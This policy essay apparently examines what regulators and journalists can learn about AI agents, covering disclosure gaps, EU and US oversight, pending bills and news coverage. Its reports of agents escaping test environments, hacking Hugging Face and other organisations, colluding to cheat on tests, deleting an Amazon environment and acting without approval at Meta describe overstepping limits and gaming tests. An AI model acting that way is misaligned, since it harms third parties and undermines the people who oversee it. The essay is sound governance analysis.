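| Whether the agent tells people by default that it is AI | 21 |
| How the agent treats websites' rules for automated visitors | 16 |

A developer with a gap in its index entry may have run tests and kept the results private. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A regulator who could fine companies for not answering would presumably get more responses.

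Business products had the largest gaps. Safety information was missing for 66% of the entries on agents that companies use to automate their work, compared with 44% for chat products such as ChatGPT. Sometimes no single company has all the information about an agent. With HubSpot's Breeze, for example, a business sets up its own agent from HubSpot's templates, and the agent runs on an OpenAI model. HubSpot cannot anticipate everything its customers will do with the agent, and the customers cannot inspect the model. An official investigating a complaint might have to question the business, HubSpot and OpenAI.

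Information about a model may also reveal little about the agent built on it. Leon Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by describing the language model but disclose little about the agent. Whether Muse keeps an address private, for example, probably depends on its memory, its tools and Robb's settings as well as on the model. According to the AI Agent Index, only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

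The index predates Muse and Dots, so it can't show how well Meta and OpenAI document them. Some developers had already published a good deal of safety information. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety items, and OpenAI had published a safety report on ChatGPT agent.

### What the European Commission can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The Commission can also demand documents and request access to a model, including its source code, so European officials no longer have to rely on what developers choose to publish.

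The Commission may soon use these powers on agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

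The law may not cover what happened. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such testing from the Act. If they are right, the Commission could examine a model that a company sells in Europe but might have no authority over an experiment in which the company's agents broke into someone else's computers.

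The Commission's questions also came after the companies' disclosures. The owners of the hacked systems might have noticed a break-in themselves, but they could have had trouble tracing it to an AI company's experiment.

Even a thorough evaluation of a model would leave out much of what officials need to know about agents. It could show how easily a stranger could manipulate the model behind Dots with hidden instructions, but not how many Europeans receive email from a dot or how many of them realise that a dot sent it.

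### A voluntary framework in Washington

American officials get their closest look at AI before a model goes on sale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that companies submit voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered theirs since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model qualified for the framework.

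Within days the government showed that it could also act without a company's agreement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, which did not return until July 1. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely after the administration gave its approval in July.

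Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. He makes the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, arguing that the steps together amount to a licence even though no single step created one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank FAI, makes the same argument.

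Just Security, another legal site, published a different reading in June, noting that the order disclaims mandatory licensing and arguing that courts would quickly block a permit system with no basis in statute. This is a good argument about what the order can legally require, but Conner's is about how companies will behave. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products, so it had a strong reason to agree to a request it could in theory have refused.

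Officials learn much more from this system about new models than about agents already in use. For example, a benchmark of hacking skills would not show that Muse was inviting buyers to an empty apartment.

### Informed officials and an uninformed public

The Trump administration finished its AI testing framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner writes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or who has seen it. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not release information about it.

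Many legislators seem to know little more than the public does. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask about the framework. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other advocacy groups complained in a letter to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments.

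The government has good reason to keep some test results secret, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks would help people who want to do the same. But the government could publish the rules, the list of companies taking part and the reasons for delaying a model without revealing any techniques.

Secrecy about the rules makes it hard for anyone to check the officials. Conner imagines a president who gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. Voters might never find out if this happened, though Conner offers no evidence that it has.

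It also makes government approval a poor information shortcut. When the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release, people could reasonably conclude that it had no remaining objection, but they could not tell what it had tested or whether those tests were relevant to an agent that sends email. A government can therefore learn more about AI each year without giving the public a better basis for judging it.

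### What three bills would let officials see

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating models, but the proposals differ on who would conduct the evaluations.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally and again before release. The earlier tests matter because the agents that hacked other systems did so during the companies' own tests, before any customer was involved. The bill would also require companies to report incidents and be more transparent, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*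 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations instead. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, also included incident reports and model cards (standard descriptions of a model), according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

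Evaluators inside a company would give the government first-hand knowledge, and they could ask an engineer about something odd the same day. But after a year in the company's offices, they might start to share its views. Outside organisations could probably hire specialists faster than a government department, but they would have reason to be lenient with a developer that chose and paid them. In either case, the public would learn only what the regulator or the company decided to publish.

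Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so they would not take effect until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it next month. The White House is moving faster on safety audits. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, Hashim and colleagues report.

States have begun to require disclosure too. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

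Mandatory incident reports would be a big improvement on voluntary ones. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said after the hacking incidents that voluntary reports had proven insufficient, and called for mandatory ones backed by the power to investigate. But such laws mainly cover serious incidents. One wasted trip to buy a keyboard would not qualify, and ten thousand might not either if each counted as a separate incident. Legislators could fix this by also requiring companies to report yearly totals for common minor failures, such as sharing information against a user's instructions.

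The SAFE AI Act might also reveal some smaller failures through lawsuits. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and people who sue can often obtain a company's records. But they would first have to know that an agent was involved.

### Officials who use AI themselves

Officials could learn about agents by using them, and many already use AI of some kind. For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in the United Kingdom, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries, and found that 68% had used generative AI at work. In the United Kingdom the share was 55%, up from 22% in a 2023 survey.

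The true figure for all public sector workers in these countries could be quite different. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a paid-survey website, and did not weight the answers. A quarter of the respondents were South African, and 84% of those had used generative AI. Without the South Africans, the overall share falls from 68% to about 63%. The questionnaire was in English even in France and Poland, which probably left out some people.

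More than half of the respondents worked in education or health care, and most had no regulatory role. Only 265 were in the survey's legislation and governance category, and 59% of them had used generative AI, compared with 79% of respondents in education.

The survey took place in March 2025, four months before ChatGPT agent came out, and did not ask about agents. Officials most often used AI to write emails, which a chatbot can do. The results show that many officials are comfortable with AI, but are weak evidence that officials know what an agent can do with an inbox.

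Officials had often started using AI on their own. In the EU countries, 65% of respondents had used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Only 25% of the EU respondents said they were aware of the AI Act, and Esnaashari and colleagues suspect that people overstated what they knew.

An official who uses an agent also learns mainly what the user sees. She would learn more if she sent a colleague some messages written by the agent and some by herself, without saying which were which.

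Legislators also struggle to keep up. Schiff (2026) writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he has spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers and is still "far from an expert". He doubts that everyone in Congress has made the same effort.

### Can experts manage without the public?

Regulators of AI agents do not yet have both enough skilled staff and full access to company records. If they did, it might seem unnecessary for ordinary people to know anything about agents.

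One problem is staffing. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said in June that the government had done "no hiring of experts" to prepare for reviewing models, according to PYMNTS. He was criticising a successor administration, but few people would dispute that AI companies compete with the government for the same specialists.

Checking ordinary consumer agents should be easier. If a competent inspector could test one agent in two days, testing all 30 in the index four times a year would take 240 days, or about one full-time job. The tests would cover basics such as whether an agent identifies itself and obeys an instruction to keep an address private. A shortage of AI scientists is therefore a poor reason to skip them.

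The government's dependence on companies for information is a harder problem. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the June action against Anthropic apparently followed a report from Amazon of a way around a model's safeguards, rather than a formal government test. Amazon may have been right to raise the alarm, but a government that relies on companies to report each other will learn mostly what they find it useful to report. Companies also miss problems in their own systems. METR, an evaluation group, reported in October that outside testing had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

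Companies also help write the rules. In October, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop. Legislators would be better able to spot such weaknesses if they had their own experts, as Congress did before it closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

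Regulators also need political support, and the evidence that they will get it is mixed. Politicians don't always wait for the public to understand a technology, and Congress has responded to agent incidents even though few voters have ever used an agent. In July, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models after a cyber incident described as "unprecedented" (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

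But legislators had passed little by mid-September, when 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The incidents that moved legislators were also dramatic, and the companies had disclosed them. Hacking by a runaway agent makes headlines, but nobody in Congress is likely to hear about a man waiting outside an apartment building. If voters don't recognise the smaller harms, legislators have little reason to give a regulator the money or the powers to look for them.

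### A safety institute few people have heard of

People can't take cues from a regulator they haven't heard of. In a January 2026 online survey of 2,010 Australian adults, only 9% said they had heard anything about recent government announcements on the Australian AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan. The share was 17% among people under 30 and 2% among those aged 60 or over. Talbot Mills Research ran the survey for the Safe AI Campaign (*Australian attitudes towards AI regulation*, 2026).

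The question covered both the institute and the plan, so even fewer people may have known about the institute. The announcements were also recent, so the share may have grown since. The campaign favours stronger rules, which gives it some interest in showing that the government should do more, but the figure is too low for that to change the conclusion much.

People seemed willing to trust the institute once they knew what it was for. After reading a short description, 57% thought it would be effective. The description was rather flattering, since it listed the institute's aims but not its budget or powers.

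If the Australian institute warned about an agent today, most Australians would first have to find out what the institute was. Some would trust it simply because it was part of the government, and others would distrust it for the same reason.

A regulator could make itself known where people encounter agents. For example, a label on agents' messages could include a link for complaints, so that recipients would know somebody was in charge of checking. This would require much less public knowledge than an advertising campaign about AI policy, and the complaints would give the regulator information that companies might not have.

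### Counting what officials miss

Officials could estimate how many failures they miss with a method biologists use to count fish. The regulator would list all the agent failures it had learned of in a given month from reports, inspections and complaints. Independent researchers with access to company records would contact a random sample of people who had received messages from agents that month and make their own list of failures.

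If the regulator knows of 200 failures and the researchers find 50, ten of which are also on the regulator's list, then the regulator knows of about a fifth of all failures, which suggests a total of around 1,000. With numbers this small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 11% to 33%. It is probably below a fifth, because recipients can describe only the failures they noticed, and a regulator is most likely to hear about those.

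The researchers should also calculate separately the share of failures the regulator caught among recipients who didn't know an agent had written to them. If the regulator caught most failures even in that group, experts could notice many of the failures on the public's behalf.

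## What journalists can find out and explain

Reporters can investigate AI agents without waiting for a new law or an official complaint. They can uncover what companies have not disclosed, explain to people who have never used an agent what agents do, and keep a problem in the news until officials respond.

### Where five stories began

| Story from 2026 | Where it began |
|---|---|
| Amazon's programming agent disrupts a cloud service (February) | Four people who knew about it |
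| An agent at Meta exposes data to the wrong employees (March) | Internal messages and an incident report |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face's own announcement |
| Anthropic's models hack three organisations (July) | Anthropic's own announcement |
| Agents take unauthorised actions online (August) | A British safety evaluation |

None of the five stories began with a court filing, a reporter's own test or an ordinary person who had received a message from an agent, though five stories are too few to show how often stories start in each way. Testing can still uncover problems, as it did with Fowler's $31 eggs and Muse's mistakes with Robb's keyboard.

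The Meta story came from a leak. The Information, a subscription news site, reported that an engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, and employees ended up with access to sensitive data they had no permission to see. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

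Officials can end up relying on such reporting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a catalogue of AI incidents. Its entry on the Meta case (2026) classifies the incident from press coverage and refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", whereas The Information had described an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw.

The Amazon story shows how hard it is to settle a dispute with a company that holds the records. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, four people told the *Financial Times* about a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, make changes by itself, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed "user error", saying someone had set up the access controls wrongly. It said the problem affected one cost-tracking tool in one of its 39 regions.

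Both accounts could be true. An engineer may have given Kiro too much access, and Kiro may then have used it badly. The *Financial Times* also reported a second incident, and Amazon called that report "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened in a different part of Amazon, so the disagreement was at least partly about where it took place.

### What Hugging Face knew and OpenAI didn't say

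Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, itself disclosed the July break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published four days later, attributes its account of the attack to the company. The day after the Axios article, OpenAI announced that the models involved were its own.

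Reuters then found that the agent had also reached systems at another company, Modal Labs, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face later clarified that the agent had used a Modal customer's unsecured code and had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. Reuters also reported that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement.

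Journalists could compare statements from OpenAI and Hugging Face because the attack involved both companies. OpenAI named the software its models had exploited to reach the internet, which Hugging Face had not done. But OpenAI did not name the four services where its models had broken into accounts, and at the end of July it still had not said exactly when it discovered its role.

Reporters had even less to work with on the three hacks by Anthropic's models. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that none of the targets had noticed and that Anthropic did not name them. The victims therefore had no reason to contact the press, and reporters could not have called them.

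A company's own staff are sometimes slow to notice what its models are doing. In the spring, OpenAI employees took weeks to realise that a group of models had begun colluding to cheat on tests, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), whose account also came from OpenAI.

Outside evaluations give journalists some independence from AI companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reported on a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online, and did not need either company to volunteer that information.

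Journalists can also use leaks to get around a company's public relations department, but leaks work best for failures that employees know about. A wasted trip to buy a keyboard probably doesn't produce an incident report that someone could leak.

Newsrooms could look for these smaller failures without asking Meta for anything, because agents' owners can see the conversations and could share them. If 300 Muse owners each shared ten conversations with buyers, reporters would have 3,000, about as many as an inspector would need to catch a one-in-a-thousand mistake. The volunteers would not be typical users, and the newsroom would have to protect the buyers' privacy.

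### Reporters who use AI

Most journalists have used AI, but surveys of them provide little information about agents. The best-known UK survey, the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, covered a broadly representative sample of 1,004 journalists between August and November 2024. The University of Oxford's *Most UK journalists perceive AI as a threat, new RISJ research reveals* reports that 56% used AI for work at least once a week and 62% saw it as a threat to journalism.

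The journalists surveyed mostly used AI for routine jobs. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reports that more than 60% used it to transcribe recordings, about half to translate, and 15% to write first drafts. A reporter can use AI to transcribe interviews for years without learning that an agent might answer a stranger's message. The survey also ended before OpenAI released its first agents for consumers.

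A newer survey by Cision, which sells public relations services, suggests that fewer journalists now avoid AI altogether. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports that about a fifth of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets said they did not use it, down from a third a year earlier. These figures cover AI of every kind.

Some newsrooms have their own agents. More than 100 *New York Times* journalists put about 4,500 questions to a tool for searching the Epstein files between February and mid-June, according to *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That is fewer than 45 each on average, or two or three a week. The tool is now part of an internal product called News Agent, which also searches the archive and checks the stylebook. Reporters who use it should learn how well AI handles documents, but not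 much about agents that spend money or contact strangers.

The Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* describes five outlets, in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy, that use agents to report, edit and publish. Their staff presumably know agents well, but they also depend on them.

### An Axios reporter's errands

*AI agents are here for real this time*, a June 2026 Axios article about the OpenAI study by Johnston and colleagues, includes the reporter's account of using agents herself. She had covered cybersecurity for years and had been wary of giving agents access to her files, browser and apps. After a month of using Codex and Claude Code, she had them filling out expense reports, sorting her email, making hair appointments and reporting packages stolen from her apartment lobby.

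Her experience makes the article easier to understand, because readers who have never heard of output tokens can picture software reporting a stolen package. A reporter who uses agents also knows what access they ask for, and can check a company's description against what happened on her own computer. A reporter who has never used them has to rely on demonstrations or other people's stories, and may still be describing the supervised agents of 2025.

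But she mostly saw agents as a user does. The article does not mention any mistakes her agents made, or what the hair salon thought of dealing with one. It says that "normal people" began letting agents use their computers at the start of 2026, though it also reports how few consumers used Codex. It quotes only one outside expert, who says agents make it easier to start unfamiliar work.

A journalist who worries less about agents after using one for a month of errands may have changed her mind because she learned that they were safer than she had thought, or because nothing had gone wrong yet. It is hard to tell which after only a month of errands. She might also find it harder to criticise a product that saves her time every day, much as a heavy user might resist a rule that takes up their time.

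OpenAI's researchers shared the study with Axios before other outlets, which gave the company some influence over who covered it first. The article does mention the study's limits, such as its reliance on a model's estimates of how long tasks would take people.

No newsroom seems to have published a conflict-of-interest policy for reporters who rely on the agents they cover. Axios labeled its reporter's experience "My thought bubble", so readers could at least separate it from the news. Newsrooms could also disclose which agents a reporter uses and who pays for them. Better still, an editor could have a second reporter play the person the first reporter's agent is dealing with, such as a hair salon receptionist answering its call.

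### Who speaks and what they talk about

Companies have long featured heavily in news about AI. The Reuters Institute's 2018 study *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* examined eight months of reporting by six British outlets and found that nearly 60% of articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives.

Later American coverage seems to have been more cautious. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, published between July 2021 and June 2022. The tone was generally careful, but more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Quoting someone else might not have changed an article's tone, though, because reporters may interview fewer people when they write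 about a harmless new product.

The largest of these studies found similar caution and suggests a reason for it. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used AI models to analyse 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects, from 12 English-language news organisations between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimate that a North American article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. But North American articles about other subjects were even more likely to be negative, at 41%.

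North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson about AI. The difference fell to 5 points once Piper and Pearman controlled for how negative each article was. North American reporters may therefore be negative about the news in general more than about AI.

Danish business coverage of AI was more positive. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, examined the headlines and subheadings of 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies and rated 47% positive and 21% negative. A third of the articles were mainly about companies' strategy and positioning, and few were about companies that did not use AI. Trade publications were more positive than national news outlets.

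Lee and Park (2026) found in *Framing Generative AI* that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy more often than its effects on culture or politics.

None of these studies covered agents specifically or included articles from 2026. They also measured topics and tone more than how much a reader could learn. An article can warn about AI throughout without mentioning that a person selling you a keyboard might be using AI to write to you.

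### Staying in the news

Officials often take longer to act than a single article stays in the news. Hugging Face announced its break-in on July 16, 2026. House members proposed a bill in response that month, but Reuters didn't report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic until December 4, 141 days after the announcement.

New facts kept the story in the news. OpenAI's announcement about its agents prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and Anthropic then found and disclosed the three hacks, which the victims had missed.

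Three weeks after its first article on Amazon, the *Financial Times* used internal briefs and emails to report that the company was holding a mandatory meeting about several outages (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon objected again, saying that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that other outlets had repeated false claims even after the *Financial Times* corrected some of them. If Amazon is right, the follow-up reporting kept attention on the issue but also helped some errors persist.

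Small failures of consumer agents rarely lead to a follow-up story on their own. A reporter could create one by repeating a test, for example by telling Muse every three months to keep an address private and publishing the results. Readers and officials could then see whether Meta had fixed the problem.

### Who the news reaches

The media publish many articles about AI, but these are still a small part of the news. The European Commission's research centre, JRC (2025), counted 293,729 articles about generative AI in mainstream European online media between January 2022 and July 2025, or nearly 7,000 a month. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* puts AI articles at 0.9% of *The New York Times*' output.

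Many of the articles about AI's risks appear in business publications. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sampled 7,983 American articles on these risks. *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider* published about a quarter of them, and NPR published 2%. These figures count articles rather than readers, so one report on national television could reach more people than dozens of *Forbes* articles.

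Specialist readers often hear about agents first. The Information put its Meta story behind a paywall, and the Amazon story spent seven hours at the top of Techmeme, an aggregator that people in the technology industry follow closely. But the more dramatic stories also reach general readers. ABC News covered Anthropic's hacks on its free website, and *The Spokesman-Review*, a newspaper in Spokane, Washington, republished The Washington Post's article the day it came out.

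No published survey seems to have asked people where they get news about agents, or compared what readers and non-readers know about them. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Pew's surveys, in which many more Americans had heard a lot about AI in 2026 than in 2022, yet almost nobody thought of agents first. News about AI clearly reached many people, but it may not have told them much about agents.

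### A trial with local newspapers

Researchers could work with about 40 local newspapers to test whether reporting narrows the awareness gap. All the papers would agree to run the same series on agents, with 20 chosen at random to run it first. Before and after the series, researchers would ask the same residents what agents can do, and show them a few messages to see whether they suspected an agent had written any.

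The comparison needs the towns still waiting for the series because people who score badly on a test often do better the second time by luck. That could make it look as though the least informed had learned the most.

With about 3,100 participants, half of them graduates, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference between how much graduates and non-graduates gained from the series. They would need more participants if people in the same town tended to give similar answers. If graduates gained more, the reporting would be widening the gap, as the knowledge-gap hypothesis predicts. Researchers could compare agent users with non-users in the same way, though they would have to recruit extra users.

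They could also pay a few hundred other people in the waiting towns to read the series. If these readers learned a lot but ordinary residents of the first 20 towns learned little, the articles would be clear enough but too few people would be reading them. If the paid readers also learned little, the newspapers would need to explain agents better before trying to reach more people.
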